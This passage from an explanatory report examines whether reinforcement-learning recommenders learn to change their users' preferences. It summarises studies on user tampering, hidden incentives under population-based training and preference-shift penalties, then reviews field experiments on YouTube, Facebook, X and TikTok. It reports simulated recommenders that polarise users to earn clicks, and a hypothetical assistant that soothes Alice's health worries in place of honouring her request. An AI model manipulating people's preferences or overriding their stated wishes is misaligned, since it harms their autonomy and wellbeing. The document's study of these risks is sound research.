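All these measures are limited because people say little about what they value compared with how much behaviour platforms can record. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe survey answers or explicit requests, so engagement remains the main target. A model can predict users' missing answers, but largely from their behaviour. If people who regret a video behave much like people who valued it, the model's predictions won't distinguish them.

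### What reinforcement learning adds

The YouTube, Facebook and Twitter cases show that a proxy can go wrong without RL. RL optimises the proxy more directly and over a longer horizon.

The two-selves model shows how a longer horizon can leave users worse off. Suppose two kinds of content both have q = 0.8 and three-minute videos, but the first has p = 0 and the second has p = 0.75. A ranker that predicts minutes watched on the next video scores both at 3 minutes. A policy whose reward is watch time over the whole session chooses the second, because it yields 24 minutes instead of 15, and this lowers the user's benefit from 5 to 2.

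RL also has more to select from, because it can choose sequences of videos. A thousand videos make about a million ordered pairs, and a policy that learns which sequences keep people watching can find combinations that scores for individual videos would not reveal. As the first table in this section shows, selecting from a larger pool raises both value and pull, and widens the gap between the option selected and the best one available.

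Optimizing over many visits gives users some protection, because people who get nothing from an app eventually stop opening it. In the model, a policy that counted future visits would not raise p above 0.833, the point where the user quits. But it would still gain by raising p close to that point, so the user would keep coming back for almost no benefit. If the platform could lengthen sessions just as much by making videos interesting for longer, the same policy would gain nothing by favoring moreish ones.

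The result therefore depends on which kinds of content are available and how users respond to them, and engagement data alone isn't enough to determine it. YouTube's live test of SlateQ found that looking ahead raised engagement. To find out whether it also widened the gap between how much people watched and how much they benefited, YouTube would have had to ask viewers in both groups what they thought of the time they spent.

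## Could a recommender learn to change its users?

A recommender can raise engagement by learning what a person likes, or by changing what the person likes so that later recommendations succeed more often. A system that maximises reward over many recommendations might learn to change users' preferences even though nobody designed it to.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that algorithms designed to maximise clicks do more than adapt to people's tastes. Over time, he writes, they will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become easier to predict. The argument has four premises:

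1. Recommendations affect people's preferences.
2. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so people who hold them produce more reward.
3. The learner's reward includes later responses, so it gains when its recommendations produce those preferences.
4. The learner has enough data and capacity to discover which recommendations do this.

Most people accept that recommendations have some effect on preferences, but they disagree about how large it is. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. They suggested that some preferences might be easier to satisfy because a platform may have more content for them, or because people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

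Russell's argument applies to fewer systems than his wording suggests, because it depends on the premise about later responses. He presents manipulation as something that click-maximising algorithms will typically learn, but most deployed rankers are supervised models with no long-term objective. He also suggests that the effect may be contributing to political polarisation. But a platform may show people a lot of extreme content simply because it attracts clicks today, and a model that predicted only the next click would show it too. Supporting Russell's claim would require evidence that the system chose the content because of its effect on later behaviour.

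### A causal diagram with a hidden variable

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turn that distinction into a definition using a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows an agent's decisions, the variables those decisions affect and the rewards that follow, with arrows from causes to effects.

The diagram needs a hidden variable, θ, for the users' interests that the app's records do not capture. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The app's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

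Recommendations can earn reward through two kinds of path in the diagram:

A₁ → S₂ → R₁

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

Here A is a recommendation, S is the recorded state and R is the reward. In the upper path, the app recommends something, the person clicks and the app receives a reward, as the designers intended. In the lower path, the recommendation changes the person's interests, which leads them to click on the next recommendation.

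User tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect θ and some change in θ would increase its expected reward. Even then, the system may not learn to do it, since it may lack the data or settle on another policy. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, its trained policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

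The comparison with that imaginary world shows whether a system recommends extreme content because people already click on it or in order to change them. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulator by switching off the effect of recommendations on preferences, but they cannot switch it off in real people. The definition also covers harmless and beneficial changes. For example, a music app would be exploiting user tampering if it played someone jazz because people who come to like jazz listen for longer, even if the listener were grateful.

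### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing the user has a different causal structure from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that scores its behaviour. The two can look alike because a user's reactions determine a recommender's reward. But the reward function, such as one point per click, stays the same when the user changes. The user is part of the environment, so changing the user changes how the environment responds to each recommendation.

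Several remedies for reward tampering assume that the states an agent observes carry no information about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. A recommender cannot meet this condition because its state consists largely of clicks, which depend on the user's interests. Without this information, the system could not learn which recommendations worked.

Another remedy is to model each user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, instead of the user's actual engagement. The system would then get no more reward for changing the user. But the model goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the app, the system would keep treating political articles as a poor choice. Updating the model from the person's behaviour would fix this, but it would also restore the reward for influencing them.

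### Five simulated users and three political sources

To test whether a learner would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives one point per click. It knows how many items it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked, but not the user's preferences. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

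| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on items from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarised. The centrist's preferences never change.

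The recommender learned through Q-learning, in a simple form that is guaranteed to converge to the best policy. With a left-wing user, the trained policy usually went through three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing items to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing items, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing items, which the user had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user mostly centrist items. The same stages appeared with four types of user that were not included in training.

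A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommended the first ten items at random and then kept to whichever source had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs led to the polarising policy even though a safer one did about as well. However, about a third of the ten random items would also come from the opposing side, so the simple rule benefits by accident from the same polarisation, which makes the comparison less clear.

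The researchers built in the effect that the learner found. They wrote a rule under which opposing content polarises people, made the change permanent within the session and let the learner practise for as long as it needed. They acknowledge that the environment is highly abstract. The simulation supports the claim that an ordinary RL algorithm will exploit such an effect when it is strong and easy to discover, but it provides no evidence about how strong the effect is in real users.

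### How the horizon changes the best policy

A worked example shows why the length of the session matters. Take a user who clicks on 40% of aligned items and 10% of opposing ones, and suppose that each opposing item multiplies the aligned click rate by 1.1. This factor is an illustration and does not come from the simulation. If the recommender shows k opposing items first and aligned items for the rest of a session of H items, the expected number of clicks is:

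clicks = 0.1k + (H − k) × 0.4 × 1.1ᵏ

In a session of 30 items, showing only aligned content gets 12 clicks. If the first six items are opposing content, they get 0.6 clicks but raise the click rate on aligned content to about 71%. The remaining 24 items then get 17.0 clicks, for a total of 17.6. The table gives the best plan for sessions of different lengths, with the click rate capped at 75% as in the simulation.

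| Items in the session | Best number of opposing items | Clicks under that plan | Clicks with aligned items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| 12 | 3 | 5.09 | 4.80 |
| 30 | 7 | 17.95 | 12.00 |

Showing the first opposing item reduces clicks by 0.3 immediately and adds 0.04 to the expected clicks on each later item. It takes eight later items to make up the loss, so showing it increases total expected clicks in a session of nine items but not in one of eight. A discount factor has a similar effect. In an endless session, showing the first opposing item increases the discounted total only if γ is above about 0.88.

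In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. They consider a user with two possible sets of preferences and a recommender that can permanently switch the user from one to the other. If the best average reward is higher after the switch than without it, every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

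A short horizon does not remove every reason to influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues identify three ways in which the horizon matters:

- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps.
- It gives the system more time to recover the cost of influencing someone.
- It can reveal costs that a short-sighted system would miss.

Shortening the horizon would reduce the incentive to polarise the user in the worked example, but it would increase the incentive to use clickbait. A system that counts only the next click will keep using misleading headlines, while one that also counts later clicks may stop because readers lose trust in the site.

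### Would this happen on a real platform?

The factor of 1.1 is very large for a single item. With a factor of 1.01, an opposing item adds only 0.004 to the expected clicks on each later item, so it takes more than 75 later items to make up for the expected clicks lost by showing it. With a factor of 1.001, it takes more than 750.

Some deployed systems have horizons too short for such small effects to matter. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, which might include a few dozen videos. But the number of choices within the horizon also matters, and Narayanan's estimate for TikTok, described in the first section, works out at about 340 videos per hour of use. Kuaishou's return-time system has a horizon of several days, but its policy only sets the weights on eight scoring models, so it could change people only in the ways those weights allow, such as by favouring videos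 that attract comments.

Real systems also explore much less than the simulated learner did. If the old policy showed an opposing item one time in 20, independently each time, a run of six would occur once in 64 million attempts, so a log would contain few examples. Weak exploration makes tampering slower to learn but doesn't rule it out, because a learner doesn't have to discover the whole plan at once. In the worked example with 30 items, a single opposing item raises the expected total from 12 to 12.86, and the learner can build on that gain.

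People may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their original preferences from drifting too far. The paper cites surveys in which users reported choosing content strategically, and psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a change.

The incentive to tamper in the worked example depends on how long a change in preferences lasts as well as how large it is, and it would be much weaker if preferences returned to baseline. If the effect of an opposing item faded by 20% with each later item, its total benefit could never exceed 0.2 clicks. That is less than the 0.3 clicks lost by showing it, so tampering would not produce a net gain over any horizon. If the effect faded by 10%, the benefit could reach 0.4 clicks, and tampering would produce a net gain after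 14 later items.

### How selection can restore the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examine a less obvious way a recommender might learn to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. A news recommender's inputs are its users, and it could make its predictions more accurate by changing their interests or driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

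A short-sighted learner normally cannot learn this, because training never credits a choice with its effects on later data. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" because the behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it would not. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal the incentive even if the performance measure stayed the same.

They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice:

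| Previous choice | Reward now for defecting | Reward now for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent trained with a discount factor of zero should ignore the next-round benefit and defect. Cooperation is the undesirable behaviour here because it represents sacrificing reward now to change future conditions, as the recommender did when it showed opposing articles.

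Ordinary short-sighted learners defected, as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes their learning rates. Many of the resulting learners cooperated. No learner looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate had better conditions and scored higher, so the outer loop copied them.

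This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current score already includes the benefit. Q-learning agents with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop also sometimes learned to cooperate, doing so 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

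The researchers also built a toy news recommender, a small supervised network that predicted which type of article a user would click. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in that topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Users would therefore have changed under any recommender, so the researchers tested whether an outer loop of population-based training would speed up the change. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among systems of equal accuracy, those with the outer loop produced more change than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was lower.

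Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's efforts benefit the next one. It greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the toy recommender.

### Do repeated live tests form such a loop?

Companies test versions of a recommender, keep the best one and use it as the baseline for the next test, which forms something like an outer loop. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that repeated training and tuning might push even short-sighted supervised systems towards long-term manipulation that increases profits.

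One important resemblance is that each person in an ordinary live test stays with the same version throughout, so a version that changes its users also benefits from the change. Suppose two versions get the same number of clicks on the first day, but one gradually narrows people's interests to topics on which they click more readily. By the third week it gets more clicks than the other, and the company launches it. The result looks the same as if that version had been better at finding what people liked. Measuring only the last day's clicks would not prevent this, just as comparing learners after every round did not prevent cooperation.

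Population-based training copies a learner's parameters, including whatever they encode about influencing the environment, while a company that retrains its models every day passes on mainly design choices, such as which features and weights to use. These choices are a much cruder means of influence. The toy experiment made a selection every ten steps, but a live test takes days or weeks and has to detect differences of a fraction of a percent amid much random variation. Engineers can also reject a winning version if they see something wrong with it. Automated experiments like those described in *AutoLR* could make the loop faster.

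Repeated live tests therefore select for influence on users if versions differ in their influence and the effect appears in the metrics. Nobody has shown that this selection is strong enough to matter. A company could look for it by moving both groups of users to the same recommender after a test. If people who had used the winning version still clicked more, that version had probably changed them. The shared recommender would have to ignore what users did during the test, because otherwise the difference might come from better records of their tastes.

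### Estimating and penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking a new policy for such effects before deploying it. They train a neural network on logs of what people saw and chose, and use it to estimate a person's current preferences from their history. They assume they know the rule that converts those preferences into choices. To test a new policy, they simulate its recommendations and the person's choices step by step, and track how the estimated preferences change.

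The training objective then scores each chosen item in three ways:

objective = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under "natural" preferences

The "natural" preferences are those the person would have developed under random recommendations. A policy that changes people to like what it shows scores well on the first term but badly on the other two.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and users tended to drift towards preferences that suited what they expected to be shown. Users with preferences in certain regions of the circle chose less randomly, so the system could get more reward from serving them. The researchers say they chose a set-up in which an RL system would act on its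 incentive to change people.

The table shows results for policies trained directly on the simulated users. The scores are totals for a sequence of recommendations.

| How the chosen items are valued | Short-sighted | RL | Short-sighted, penalised | RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
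| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, RL produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted policy, but users chose items that had almost no value by their original standards. The short-sighted policy shifted users in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, RL kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalised policy has the highest sum, partly because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum.

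The penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with ordinary RL and left it 8% below that of the short-sighted policy. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but platforms launch new systems for gains of a few tenths of a percent, so few would accept it voluntarily. The loss could be much smaller on a real platform, since the simulation was designed so that changing users would increase engagement.

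In practice, a company would have to rely on the network's estimates. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained the policies inside the learned model, the penalised policy still did much better than the unpenalised one. But the model's estimate for the unpenalised policy was 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. The estimates ranked the policies correctly but made the harmful one look much safer than it was, so a company that approved any policy above a fixed score could have been misled.

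### Which changes count as safe?

The method depends on which preferences engineers choose as the baseline. Using a person's initial preferences would penalise a news app for informing its readers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and add random recommendations to approximate having no recommender.

Random recommendations influence people too. In the simulation, they moved preferences in roughly the opposite direction from the RL policy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender should mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. They also point out that people's views might become more extreme without any recommender, in which case a policy that matched the natural change would help produce it.

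Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for systems that serve people whose preferences change, and all eight have serious weaknesses. For example, judging everything by a person's initial preferences can trap them in those preferences. The strictest proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person, changed and unchanged, would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In several of their examples, no policy except doing nothing meets this condition.

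They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe in them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time afterwards, so a policy that maximizes the total will convert him if it makes at least three recommendations. Most people would object to this. But the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, such as persuading someone to take up a difficult activity that they come to love, so the mathematics cannot determine which change is acceptable.

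### What separates manipulation from influence

Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider four features that a definition of manipulation might include:

- **Incentive.** Changing the person increases the system's reward during training.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning to produce the change, which distinguishes a consistent strategy from an accident. This does not require a mind.
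- **Covertness.** The person does not know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The change leaves the person worse off.

None of these is enough alone. An RL system that chooses mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. A system might harm someone by accident while trying out random recommendations. Most people don't understand how their feed works, so covertness alone would apply to nearly all recommendation. Deciding whether a change of political opinion harmed someone requires a political judgement.

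Awareness and consent provide a more useful distinction. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence them is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation requires the person to be unaware in some relevant way, though it is hard to say exactly what they would need to know.

Someone might start watching chess videos every evening after an app recommends one. The person may always have liked chess, in which case the recommendation matched an existing taste. The video may have created the taste, even though the app recommended it only because a click was likely. Or an RL policy may have recommended it because people who take up chess watch more videos later. The log could look the same in all three cases. Even in the third, the person may be delighted with the new hobby.

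Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Answers given in advance are harder for the recommender to influence, but they may rule out changes that people would later be glad of. Answers given afterwards can allow for those changes, but are easier for the recommender to influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her later satisfaction, instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up happily eating fast food and would approve of the change if asked.

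## What do field studies show about effects on users?

The best-known claim that a deployed RL system changed its users is about YouTube. In *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019), Kevin Roose called YouTube's system, Reinforce, "a kind of long-term addiction machine". He argued that YouTube's algorithm had helped steer young men towards the far right, and that adding RL had helped far-right creators.

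His evidence came from three main sources. Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old who had left the far right, gave him a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. Current and former employees said anonymously that YouTube's leaders had been obsessed with engagement. In a talk in February 2019, Minmin Chen, lead author of the REINFORCE paper, said that the system had raised views by nearly 1% and was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. She also said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state."

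The dates don't fit the claim well. Cain found his first far-right creator in late 2014, and Roose considers Cain's transformation complete by November 2016. If Chen was describing a launch from the previous two years, the RL system reached viewers in 2017 at the earliest. It was probably running by 2018, when YouTube began recommending the left-wing videos that made Cain doubt his views. Chen's remark is also ambiguous, because "state" is a technical term in RL, and the published system counted rewards over only 4 to 10 hours.

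YouTube confirmed that it used RL but said it did so to correct a bias towards popular videos, which matches the published tests. It also said that, on average, people who watched one extreme video were then recommended less extreme ones, but it declined to share the data.

According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), Roose began investigating because extremists kept mentioning YouTube when he asked how they had been radicalised. Such interviews can show that YouTube played a part in some people's lives, but not how many others received similar recommendations and did not change.

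### Audits and browsing records

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review several ways researchers have tested the wider claim about YouTube, then present their own experiments. They distinguish a filter bubble, in which recommendations resemble what a person has already watched, from a rabbit hole, in which the recommendations also become more extreme.

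In an audit, researchers record what the recommender offers to accounts that follow a fixed rule. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. The videos became slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations. Brown and colleagues asked real people to log in and follow a rule, such as clicking the first recommendation, more than 20 times in a row. The slant of the videos correlated modestly with each person's ideology, and the recommendations leaned centre-right for everyone.

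Ribeiro and colleagues examined 330,000 videos and the comments of nearly six million users. People who commented on milder "alt-lite" channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. Some recommendations led from alt-lite channels to alt-right ones, but the researchers found none that led directly from mainstream media to the alt-right.

Browsing panels, which record what volunteers watch, suggest a smaller role for the recommender. A 2021 panel study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people often reached political videos through links on other sites. It also found that viewing of radical content did not, on average, increase over time or during a session. Another study, co-written by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, found that most viewers of extremist channels already subscribed to them.

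Neither audits nor panel studies isolate the recommender's effect. In an audit, YouTube makes recommendations to an account with no person choosing what to watch. Panel studies record what people chose, but not what else YouTube offered them.

### Bots that start with a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and chose 125, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three chose 60 by rule: the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar or a random video from the home page. The researchers compared how partisan the resulting selections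 were:

gap = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of the rule-following account's viewing

A positive gap means that following recommendations led to less partisan videos than the person had watched.

| Rule | Baseline gap | In standard deviations of partisanship | Added for each far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
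| Random from home page | 0.047 | 0.59 | 0.002 |

The baseline is the estimate before adding the effects of earlier viewing. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for people who had watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching the videos a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after the accounts had watched about 30 of these videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

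Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, and that recommendations, if they have any effect, make it more moderate. Their study is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2023 led passive viewers to ever more extreme videos, but it doesn't test whether YouTube had changed what people wanted. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, that person's viewing would be more partisan than the rule-following accounts' viewing, and the method would count the difference as the person's own preference.

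The experiments also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and covered only desktop users. They took place after YouTube's 2019 changes, which the company said had cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system to test it.

### Real viewers on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations taken from YouTube's network. In the balanced version, two agreed with the last video and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three agreed and one opposed it. Sessions lasted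 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for instance, the share of liberal videos they chose was 12 percentage points lower. But most effects on a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 would result if a fifth of people moved one step on every five-point question.

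The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" hypothesis by assigning 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at the same level. Moderates' responses did differ depending on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion.

Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of research: the median exposure in comparable experiments that Liu and colleagues reviewed was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found effects. But twenty-three minutes is very short compared with years of daily viewing, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group. Their recommendations also followed a fixed rule that ignored each person's history. The experiments therefore measure the effect of slanted recommendations, while the theory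 of user tampering concerns a system that learns which recommendations influence which users.

### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users. In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave people a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other political side. None of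 eight attitude measures changed, including feelings about the opposing party and belief in false claims.

An experiment on X produced a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in mid-2023 to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. X had already let users choose their feed, and some participants had been using the ranked one and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

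| Outcome | Switched on: stayed chronological | Switched on: moved to ranked | Switched off: stayed ranked | Switched off: moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

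The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. X's ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and some people who switched to it started following conservative activists. They would still follow those accounts after switching the algorithm off, so the activists' posts would also appear in their chronological feed. This resembles auto-induced distributional shift, because the ranker's choices changed the information later feeds would use. X's ranker was trained to predict engagement, so the effect did not require RL.

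The comparison has weaknesses. Only 1,206 participants started with the chronological feed. They had chosen it themselves, so they may have reacted differently from other users for reasons the researchers could not measure.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of content in users' feeds. A browser extension intercepted the ranked feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

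Two experiments, each with its own control group, left feeds unchanged for three days. One then moved hostile posts far down the feed for a week, and the other added more of them. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
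| Feelings towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The study appeared in *Science* in 2025. Northeastern University gives the published effect as about two points in each direction, which Piccardi and colleagues compare with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. The effects on anger and sadness did not last until the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

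Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that a platform could adopt the change with little loss of engagement. The experiment was too small to establish this. Daily sessions were 1.49 in the group with fewer hostile posts and 1.53 in its control group, a difference of about 3%, while companies make launch decisions over differences of a tenth of a percent.

### Why the results differ

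These findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things for different people. The users in the Meta experiments had spent years with a ranked feed. If ranking had already influenced whom they followed and what they believed, three months without it might change little. The X experiment found the same null result for people who switched the algorithm off.

Political news was a small part of what Facebook users saw, but nearly half the posts in the X participants' feeds were political, so a ranker on X has more political posts to promote or demote.

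Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views of a current investigation, which can change within weeks, but not on feelings about a party, which are usually more stable. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but by selecting the posts most likely to affect those feelings. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly notes that changing the ideological mix often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. The expert also cautions that the reranking study took place in the most heated phase of an election and measured only short-term effects.

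Like the companies' own live tests, all these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, so they don't measure whether ranking changes what people write. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta study.

### Habit, mental health and time on the app

For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its partners ran more than 30 automated TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. Some accounts rewatched videos about mental health, and after five to six hours, nearly half the videos TikTok showed them were related to mental health and potentially harmful. That was about ten times the level for accounts that showed no interest in mental health. In a 2025 follow-up in France, researchers ran three accounts by hand and watched the sad videos that appeared. Within 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely about mental health,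 and within 45 minutes, two of the accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

These studies show how quickly TikTok can concentrate a child's feed on a harmful subject. The accounts were not run by real teenagers, who might have lost interest in the subject, and the studies did not measure any child's mood. They therefore can't show how often teenagers get such a feed or how it affects them.

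The best causal evidence on wellbeing comes from experiments that paid adults to stop using an app. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and political polarisation fell. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, deactivating Facebook for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. These average benefits are small, and neither experiment included children.

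In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song temporarily paid people to use social media less. Participants still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. People also used their phones less when they could set limits for themselves in advance. Using an economic model, the researchers attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. This supports the earlier distinction between returning to an app out of satisfaction and returning out of habit.

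Deactivating an account removes friends' posts, advertisements, notifications and about an hour of daily use as well as the ranking, so the effects of deactivation can't be attributed to the ranking. Endless scrolling and autoplay, which feature in the EU's preliminary findings on TikTok, could keep people on an app regardless of how it ranks content.

Changing the feed does not fully separate the effects of content from the effects of time spent, because a different ranking can also change how long people stay. Suppose a new ranker makes each hour on an app 10% less harmful but increases use by 20%. Total harm then rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, so some of its political effect could come from heavier use. The reranking study is less affected by this problem, since time on X did not change significantly.

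Gauthier and colleagues also measured wellbeing and found no significant effect from ranking. They estimated that switching the algorithm on lowered wellbeing by 0.033 standard deviations. The P value of 0.344 implies a 95% interval from a gain of about 0.04 to a loss of about 0.10, so the experiment can't rule out a harm as large as the benefit of deactivating Facebook.

### Why outsiders cannot attribute an effect to RL

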